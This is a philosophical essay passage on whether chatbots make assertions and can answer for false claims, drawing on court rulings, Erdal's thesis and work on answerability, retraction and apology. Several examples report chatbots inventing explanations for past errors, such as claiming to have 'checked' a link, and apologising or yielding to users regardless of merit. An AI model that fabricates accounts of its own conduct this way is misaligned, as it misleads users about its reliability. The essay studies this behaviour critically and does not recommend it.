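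Moffatt had to show that Air Canada had been careless and that relying on the chatbot had cost money. The German association only had to show that the answers were misleading and could influence customers' decisions, though the court added that the company should have anticipated the question. DLA Piper suggests that courts may in effect be making companies strictly liable for their chatbots, meaning liable even without carelessness. That fits the German ruling better than the Canadian one. The Hamm court also left open whether a company would be responsible for a false answer that a user had provoked with a loaded question. This could matter a good deal because some chatbots readily agree with their users. A 2025 California law stops defendants from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm", though they can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable.

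Neither ruling settles who made the assertion. Air Canada would have had to pay on any of these accounts of what happened.

| Who asserted that a refund was available? | Why Air Canada might still be liable |
|---|---|
| Air Canada, through the chatbot | It carelessly told a customer something false |
| The chatbot itself | It is responsible for whatever serves customers on its behalf |
| Nobody | It carelessly published a sentence that customers were likely to believe |

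Liability also depends on facts unrelated to who spoke. If Moffatt had read the chatbot's answer and stayed at home, there would have been no loss to compensate, but that would not have changed whether the answer was an assertion.

The Canadian case exposes a weakness in the proxy view. Green and Michel's argument covers a proxy that keeps within its principal's commitments. Air Canada's policy ruled out refunds after travel, so the chatbot's answer fell outside the airline's commitments. The argument therefore doesn't show that Air Canada asserted it, just as Nickel's errand example leaves open who answers if Lisa does her job badly. A better version would make the principal answer for whatever listeners can reasonably take it to have authorised. Lawyers apply much the same test to an employee who appears to have authority. A customer can reasonably assume that an airline's chatbot speaks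 for the airline about fares, but a user has no good reason to assume that a software company has a view on her marriage.

The law may influence who counts as the speaker. Nickel expects legal decisions to affect how seriously people take what computers tell them, and after a few such rulings, customers have better grounds for treating a chatbot's answer as the company's word. But holding the company responsible doesn't make the chatbot better at weighing corrections. Aesthetify stopped the false answers partly by filtering out the German word for "specialist", which presumably also stopped the chatbot from truthfully saying that another doctor at the practice was a specialist.

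### Complaining to the chatbot

When a user passes on something false that a chatbot told her, other people usually hold *her* to account. Erdal's master's thesis, *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (2025), mentions a report for the Norwegian municipality of Tromsø that was meant to provide the factual grounds for closing eight schools. Eleven of the sources it cited did not exist. Its authors admitted that they had relied on ChatGPT, and faced media scrutiny and formal investigations. On Brandom's account, someone who repeats an assertion can refer any challenge to the original speaker, but naming ChatGPT did not protect these authors from scrutiny. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025), which also draws on Brandom, argues that if machines can't be responsible for what they do, this affects when their outputs can serve as reasons for belief.

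In private, however, users do take up errors with the chatbot. Erdal searched a large collection of real conversations and found 24 in which a user kept treating an obvious error as a problem over several messages, then closely analysed excerpts from six. Some users contradicted the chatbot with what they knew, or tested it with questions whose answers they already knew. Others asked whether it had made something up or deceived them, or simply complained. One user asked ChatGPT for a link to laptop software and received one wrong link after another. The thesis takes its title from a complaint in which the chatbot is called both "a robot" and "mister". Erdal calls such a thing a *socioinstrument*, which people treat partly as a faulty tool and partly as someone who should answer for what it did.

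Erdal looked for users who persisted, so the 24 conversations don't show how common such persistence is. Many people probably close the window. But Green and Michel cite experiments by Markus Kneer in which people were willing to say that a machine had lied and had done something wrong, so the attitude isn't confined to a few exasperated users.

How people treat a chatbot is weak evidence of what it is, though. Erdal describes an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel in which participants thought they were trying a new form of psychotherapy. They asked yes-or-no questions about their personal problems and received answers chosen at random. They still took the answers to be deliberate, and often reported what the therapist had meant by them. People can evidently take random words to come from someone who means something by them and could be asked to explain it.

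Chatbots encourage this by producing explanations when users ask for them. In the laptop conversation, ChatGPT apologised and suggested that the link might have changed "since I last checked", although it had never checked. Erdal calls this *performative accountability*. When a user treats the chatbot as able to account for its mistake, it produces what looks like an account, even though it has no memory of why it gave the earlier answer. That can be worse than no explanation, because the user may believe it. But a speaker can deal with a false claim without knowing how she came to make it. A chatbot with web access could open the page, find that the link doesn't work and withdraw it without inventing an explanation.

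## Whether responsiveness is enough for answerability

Suppose a chatbot opens a link it has given a user, finds nothing there and tells the user that the link was wrong. Nobody has penalised it, and perhaps nobody could, but it has done much of what people expect from a speaker who has said something false. Whether it has answered for its claim depends on whether a speaker can owe people an answer without being open to a penalty.

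### Owing an answer and bearing a cost

Philosophers have discussed this mainly in connection with moral responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, Gary Watson distinguished two kinds in 1996. An action is *attributable* to someone if it shows what she values, so that it makes sense to call her cruel or generous because of it. She is *accountable* for it if other people may also demand better of her and respond harshly when she falls short. Harsh responses can be unfair in a way that descriptions can't. If a man's squalid childhood made it extremely hard for him to learn to respect moral standards, that may be a reason to blame him less, though his cruelty is still attributable to him. Luvisotto, in *Two Faces of Responsibility for Beliefs*, complains that philosophers who write about beliefs have copied the idea of accountability and neglected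 attributability. Calling a colleague gullible, for instance, attributes a mistake to her way of thinking without penalizing her for it.

David Shoemaker added a third kind of responsibility in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011). Someone is *answerable* if others may ask for and assess the reasons she thinks justify what she did. To hold her accountable is to sanction her. Smith's reply (2012), which has the same title, retells two of Shoemaker's examples. In one, Martha hints every year about the anniversary present she would like, and every year her husband George buys her carnations, her least favorite flowers. She is disappointed and stops hinting. In the other, she discovers that George has been having several affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks that Martha holds George answerable for the carnations and accountable for the affairs.

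If Shoemaker is right, a middle position is possible, in which a speaker owes her listeners reasons and retractions but nobody may properly punish her for a false claim. Some philosophers have wanted such a position for adults. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Derk Pereboom uses "answerability" for a kind of responsibility that people can accept even if they doubt that anyone truly deserves blame. English law treats a nine-year-old witness similarly, since lawyers may question her but the court can't fine her for lying.

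In both of these cases a penalty would hurt, and the objection is that it would be undeserved or unfair. A chatbot is different if Butlin and Viebahn are right that nothing is bad for it. Nobody would need to protect it from unfair treatment, and users could distrust it as much as they like. It would fail to be accountable only because a penalty could not harm it.

### What would defeat the middle position

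The position fails if answerability and accountability are the same thing, as Smith believes. She changes the carnation story so that Martha loses patience and resentfully asks George why he bothers. George and what he did are the same in both versions, so it would be odd if her outburst made him responsible in a new way. Smith places disappointment, resentment and open reproach on one scale, and thinks they all require only that George be answerable. How far up the scale Martha may go depends partly on how serious his failure was.

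Smith's argument partly helps the middle position, because it implies that being liable to penalties isn't what makes George answerable. But it also implies that it must be appropriate to criticize anyone who is answerable, at least mildly, for example by saying "You should have checked". If it makes no sense to say that to a chatbot, then it also makes no sense to ask it for reasons.

Smith thinks that a demand for justification makes sense only if the thing in question reflects the person's own judgement of reasons. Nobody can sensibly ask a woman to justify her height or her heartbeat, so "Why are you so short?" can only be a request for a cause. When someone asks a chatbot "Why did you say Sydney?", the question can be a request for a cause, such as how often the word appeared in the training text, or for grounds. If only the request for a cause ever makes sense, then by this test a chatbot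 is no more answerable for "Sydney" than a thermometer is for its reading.

Some evidence suggests that the question can also be a request for grounds. Williams and Bayne describe work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2024), who found patterns inside two language models that tracked whether a statement was true. By shifting these patterns, they could make the models treat false statements as true and true statements as false. So what such a model says seems to depend partly on something like an assessment of whether the statement is true, though other researchers are wary of calling these patterns beliefs.

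Chatbots invent explanations for their earlier answers, but this is a weaker objection to their answerability than it seems, because people invent explanations too. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that people often make up justifications for their moral views after the fact. Smith replies that a quick reaction can still embody a judgement. She adds that people can be answerable without remembering their reasons, as long as they had some and can reasonably be expected to defend them.

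Watson raises a different difficulty. He argues that a demand makes sense only if its recipient can understand it. A driver who shouts at a car that won't start isn't demanding anything of it. If a chatbot treats "That's wrong" only as more information about the topic, the user isn't demanding anything of it either.

The timing of the question also matters. *Moral and Criminal Responsibility*, a chapter that draws on Watson, argues that we have to consider what a person is capable of when we hold him answerable, as well as what he was capable of when he acted. If a user asks a company's newest model why an older one said "Sydney", the new model may well correct the mistake, but it can't give the older model's reasons.

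The chapter also argues that whoever holds someone answerable must be ready to listen to the answer. This requirement is a good way to distinguish asking a speaker for reasons from adjusting its behavior. A developer who feeds thousands of thumbs-down ratings into training is adjusting the chatbot and isn't waiting for a reply. But if a chatbot says the capital of Australia is Canberra, and a user objects that it is Sydney, reads the chatbot's reasons and drops her objection, she has treated the chatbot as answerable, perhaps mistakenly, rather than adjusted it.

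### Why a better thermometer still isn't answerable

Williams and Bayne hold that chatbots can be proto-asserters because they share some features with asserters, including partial sanctionability and, in some cases, appropriate responsiveness to correction. The self-recalibrating thermometer is awkward for them because it seems to have both. They reply that it lacks many other features of asserters. It can't defend or explain its readings, it doesn't switch between stating, asking and pretending, and it has no real understanding of its outputs or anything much like beliefs. They say that calling the thermometer a proto-asserter would seem less absurd if it had all these features.

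This reply may suggest that responsiveness matters very little and that the other features are what make a speaker answerable. We can test this by improving only the thermometer's responsiveness. Suppose an engineer adds a second sensor, so that when someone presses the button, the thermometer compares the two readings and recalibrates only if they disagree. It now responds correctly to nearly every correction, sound or unsound, so it would score far better than Cleo. The engineer can even make it display the second reading as evidence when someone challenges the first. It still seems wrong to say that the thermometer owes anybody an answer.

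The thermometer responds to too narrow a range of corrections. It cannot take in a neighbour's remark that both its sensors are in direct sunlight, whereas a chatbot that had reported the temperature from the same sensors could do so and withdraw the figure. To respond to objections that nobody planned for, a speaker has to grasp what her claim means and what would count against it. The understanding and the belief-like states on Williams and Bayne's list therefore make this wider responsiveness possible and are not alternatives to it. The ability to switch between stating, asking and pretending seems less important, since a witness who could only state facts and reply to questions about them would still be answerable for her evidence.

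The reverse thought experiment gives a similar result. A chatbot could understand its claims as well as any chatbot does and defend them fluently, but never give one up. Asking it to withdraw a false claim would be pointless. It would resemble MacFarlane's speaker who admits her claim was untrue but stands by it.

Responsiveness over a wide range is much of what answerability requires, but it shows only that a speaker can give an answer, not that she owes one. An expert in a café who overhears a false remark about bridges could correct it, but he doesn't owe anyone a correction, because the remark wasn't his. A speaker owes an answer for a claim if she has put it forward for other people to rely on. Several critics of the idea that chatbots make assertions can therefore agree that chatbots respond to corrections and still deny that the claims are the chatbots' own.

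### Rules for trainers and rules for speakers

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars distinguished two kinds of rules in *Language as Thought and as Communication* (1969). Some rules concern how things ought to be. Clock chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour, for example, but a clock can't follow that rule. Its keeper has to wind and repair it so that the chimes strike on time. Other rules concern what somebody ought to do, and a person can follow one of these only if she can recognise when it applies.

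Sellars thought that children first meet language through rules about how things ought to be. A child looking at a red ball ought to say "red" when asked its colour. Her parents know this and correct her until she does. At that stage she conforms to the rule because her parents uphold it, but she isn't yet obeying it. Later she applies such rules herself and eventually teaches them to others.

The two-year-olds who adopted their parents' wording were mostly still trainees in this sense. A three-year-old who tells off a toy elephant for saying something false has begun to act as a trainer.

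Chatbots also look like trainees, since developers decide what replies they should give and adjust the model until it gives them. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, thinks that even this comparison is too generous. Parents who correct a child treat her as having committed herself to something, whereas training, on Sambrotta's view, only fits a model to statistical patterns in text. A chatbot therefore responds to norms about which words tend to occur together, and doesn't partly grasp the norms of assertion. Sambrotta rejects proto-assertion for this reason and calls chatbots' outputs "degenerate speech acts", which look like assertions but lack their commitments.

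This describes a pretrained model better than one that developers have fine-tuned for correctness. If they reward replies for being true, the model tends to give true replies because people uphold a norm about truth, much as the child says "red" because her parents uphold a norm about colours. It doesn't matter that the model learns statistically, since one could also describe a child's learning in terms of connections between brain cells. Sambrotta's stronger point is that people go on to hold one another to these norms.

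It is hard to say whether chatbots get that far. Language models often grade other models' answers, but a model that grades well may merely conform to a further rule about how grades ought to be. A chatbot that can take up a rule someone has only just stated gives better evidence. When Pulipaka and colleagues told chatbots to put accuracy first, the chatbots gave in to pressure far less often, with no retraining. That looks like applying a rule about what to do. But the models that misjudged what Robin could assert seem to have had a shallow grasp of a closely related rule. Chatbots are probably still mostly trainees.

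If a chatbot falls only under rules about how its outputs ought to be, then the company that trained it is answerable for those outputs, and complaints should go to the company. Similarly, when a clock chimes late, people complain to its keeper and not to the clock.

### Owning a claim

Leighton similarly distinguishes *norm-sensitivity* from *norm-responsibility*. A norm-sensitive system adjusts its output when it breaks a norm. A norm-responsible speaker also recognises that the norm binds her and that she is responsible for defending or withdrawing her claim. Leighton calls this a difference in kind and says today's chatbots are only norm-sensitive.

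Leighton divides norm-responsibility into four capacities: owning one's claims, acknowledging one's errors as one's own, giving a justification while understanding what it is for, and bearing the consequences. The last belongs to accountability and the other three to answerability. He groups all four because he thinks they depend on awareness of oneself as a speaker. But a speaker could have that awareness, and use it to defend what she says, even if she could not suffer for her mistakes. The dying victim who names his attacker is very nearly such a speaker.

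Leighton argues that a responsible speaker would have to recognise her earlier reasoning as her own, treat it as a commitment, and resolve any conflict between it and what she says later. Many chatbots now write out their reasoning before they reply, which can look like self-awareness. But a chatbot, he says, may reason that an action is right and then, when someone rewords the dilemma, reason that it is wrong, without registering any tension.

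His reply suggests a test in which researchers give a chatbot a record of both conclusions and see whether it points out the conflict unprompted, then withdraws one conclusion or explains why the two cases differ. The small models that Yang and Jia studied would probably do badly, since they took back few of the wrong answers they contradicted elsewhere. If a later model did well, Leighton could still say that it was only showing a more elaborate sensitivity to norms. He would then need some other sign of ownership, because pressure to resolve inconsistencies is a large part of what he says chatbots lack.

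A difference in kind also doesn't show that there is a sharp boundary. Reading differs in kind from recognising a shop by the colours of its sign, yet children get from one to the other gradually. Leighton says his claim concerns current systems, but also that better training won't close the gap because the distinction is conceptual. But a distinction between two concepts doesn't determine which of them a future system will fall under.

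### Respect for the listener

In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) looks instead at a speaker's attitude to her listener. A speaker has *discursive respect* if she tends to give the listener's goal in the conversation its proper weight and to speak accordingly. Suppose you ask a lost-looking stranger at a station whether he needs help. He says yes, and you tell him that you were just curious and wish him luck. Almotahari thinks this is rude and also shows that you don't know how to hold a conversation. His argument about chatbots runs roughly as follows.

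1. When an activity depends on cooperation, someone whose partner shows her respect ought to return it, because otherwise she takes advantage of the partner's efforts.
2. So if a chatbot had discursive respect for its user, she would owe it the same.
3. She doesn't. She can close the tab in the middle of its reply without owing it an apology, whereas she would owe one to a person if she walked away while he was speaking.
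4. So the chatbot has no discursive respect for her.
5. Giving someone one's word requires the ability to speak with such respect.
6. So chatbots can't make assertions, in the sense of giving someone their word.

Some people feel they ought to be polite to chatbots. Almotahari compares them to players who feel uneasy when a video game rewards cruelty to virtual animals, although they know the animals aren't real.

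The third step seems right about present chatbots, but perhaps for a different reason. Almotahari suggests that we owe discursive respect to those whom its absence could harm, for instance by making them feel small. A chatbot might then take full account of the user's goal and still have no claim to her respect, because nothing she does can harm it. He already allows that the duty to return respect can lapse. An adult may have discursive respect for a very young child, who owes none in return because she can't yet do her share of the work. It isn't clear why the duty couldn't also lapse towards a speaker that does its share but can't suffer.

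So this argument, too, depends on whether chatbots have interests. It also leaves largely open whether chatbots are answerable, because a user who is free to close the tab can still have good reason to ask for evidence first.

### Questioning the norms themselves

A further condition comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who holds that anyone who speaks to reach an understanding implicitly claims that her words are true, that it is right to say them and that she is sincere. Others can challenge her on each point. Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, grants that chatbots correct mistakes when users point them out, but argues that they can't reflect on the norms they work under and change course. If developers ban certain words, for example, a chatbot can't use them, contest the ban or revise it.

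Contesting a ban is different from revising it. A bank clerk may have no power to change a rule about what she can tell customers, but she is still answerable for what she tells them. A filter on one word doesn't stop a chatbot from producing an argument against the filter. Monti could reply that the chatbot would produce the argument without reflection. But then the banned word is a poor illustration, because the lack of reflection would matter just as much if developers had banned nothing.

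This kind of reflection also matters more for some norms than for others. People often have reason to ask whether a word should be banned, but seldom whether speakers should have grounds for what they say. To answer for the claim that Canberra is the capital of Australia, a speaker must be able to test it against evidence. It is much less clear that she must also be able to rethink the norm that makes evidence relevant.

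### Apologising and retracting

Chatbots often apologize when they take back an answer. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, in *Chatbot apologies*, argue that these apologies are empty. They start from the philosopher Nick Smith's account of the most serious kind of apology, which he calls *categorical*. It has twelve typical features, such as accepting responsibility, identifying the moral principle at stake, promising not to repeat the wrong, and feeling sorrow or guilt. A *rote* apology, like a bank's recorded apology for a delay, has hardly any of them. Magnus and colleagues think chatbots can give at most a rote apology, however detailed it sounds.

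In one of their examples, a user opened a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by saying that a wrong answer it had given the other day had cost $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and wanted to help make things right, then asked what the topic had been. It apologised with only the user's word as evidence that it had made the mistake.

Magnus and colleagues object that chatbots apologise whether or not a complaint has any basis, and that even if a chatbot does better afterwards, this doesn't show a change of heart. Only the second objection concerns what kind of thing a chatbot is. The first describes a failure to weigh the complaint, as when Ada gives way to every correction, and a better chatbot could avoid it. Magnus and colleagues themselves say that a chatbot's apologies could be informative if it apologised more for graver mistakes and refused to apologise when it had made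 none.

Retracting a claim requires less than apologising for it. Someone who says "I was wrong, it's Canberra" tells her listeners to stop relying on what she said before. She needn't feel remorse, and she may have nothing to feel remorse about. For example, a woman who says she has a cat at home, not knowing that thieves have just taken it, owes her listener a correction but no apology.

Magnus and colleagues also argue that an apology requires first-person attitudes, and that a chatbot uses the word "I" only because its training text is full of it. This argument could threaten retractions too, since one might say that a speaker can't withdraw a claim unless she recognises it as hers. But a retraction mainly has to pick out the right claim and reach the people relying on it. Magnus and colleagues mention a proposal that chatbots should avoid first-person pronouns. A chatbot that did so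 could still output "The answer above is wrong, and the capital is Canberra", which would give the user the correction she needs without suggesting remorse.

### What the stricter conditions imply about three-year-olds

Anyone who defends a condition that excludes both chatbots and three-year-olds has to explain why adults treat small children as speakers. The table gives a likely verdict on each condition. Nobody has directly tested three-year-olds on most of them.

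| Condition | Do three-year-olds meet it? | What its defender can say about them |
|---|---|---|
| Applying rules oneself (Sellars) | Partly, since they criticise false statements | Every speaker starts as a trainee |
| Norm-responsibility (Leighton) | Probably not in full | They can take part in language without it |
| Discursive respect (Almotahari) | Perhaps not reliably | Very young children don't assert in the strict sense |
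| Reflection on norms (Monti) | Probably not | People become responsible speakers gradually |
| Ability to apologise sincerely (Magnus and colleagues) | Probably not in full | The condition concerns apologies and needn't apply to claims |

Almotahari accepts most openly that very young children don't assert in his strict sense. He says that we "manage" them instead of blaming them when they are uncooperative, and that they pass on knowledge in a different way from adults. They still make assertions in the ordinary sense, as a tomato is still a vegetable to a cook. However, the four-year-old witness in *R v Barker* had to reply to a lawyer's questions about what she had said. If she wasn't asserting in Almotahari's strict sense, a speaker can be answerable without asserting in that sense, so his condition doesn't settle who is answerable.

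Leighton uses the example of a two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie to show that people can take part in language without the complicated intentions that some theories require. He could also say that they can take part without norm-responsibility. But since he thinks that speakers either have norm-responsibility or lack it, a three-year-old who lacks it would be in the same class as a chatbot. He could avoid this by allowing that the child has some of the four capacities and not others, which would make norm-responsibility look more like a matter of degree.

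Monti can appeal to Habermas's claim, which he quotes, that people join a linguistic community by "gradually acquiring the status of a member" through practice. On this view, a three-year-old is on her way to a status that chatbots aren't approaching, because they don't share the way of life in which children acquire it. This explains why it is worth asking her for reasons before she can give good ones, but not why her retraction should count for more today than a chatbot's if both have checked the facts and withdrawn a false claim.

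### Whether a speaker can partly assert something

Green and Michel would say none of this makes a three-year-old a partial asserter. In a passage quoted by Williams and Bayne, Green and Michel call promising, asserting, appointing and betting "qualitative rather than quantitative notions". Someone who bets half her savings has still fully made a bet. Williams and Bayne think assertion comes in degrees. They leave open whether a toddler or a chatbot is closer to full assertion, though they suspect it is the toddler.

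Part of the disagreement disappears once we separate acts from abilities. A boy can be partly able to promise without ever having half-promised anything. Green and Michel could also allow borderline cases, since a man with thinning hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not. But when a toddler who has just been to the zoo says "zoo!", the utterance doesn't seem borderline in that way, because it clearly has some features of an assertion and clearly lacks others.

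An assertion brings several duties, such as explaining it and retracting it. A speaker could acquire these duties one by one, as Williams and Bayne would expect, even if each is all or nothing in a given case, as Green and Michel would want. The toddler's father can ask whether she means the zoo or the farm, and expect her to correct herself if she has mixed them up, but he can't sensibly ask for her evidence yet. By the time she is four or five, he can ask for it, at least in simple cases.

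A chatbot would have different features of answerability from a toddler. Within a conversation, a user can ask for evidence, point out a contradiction or call for a retraction, and a good chatbot will often respond well. But its explanation of why it gave an earlier answer may be unreliable, and the user usually can't get it to correct the same mistake in conversations with other people. The toddler is much worse at defending what she says, but when her father asks her about the zoo again tomorrow, he will be asking the same child who went.
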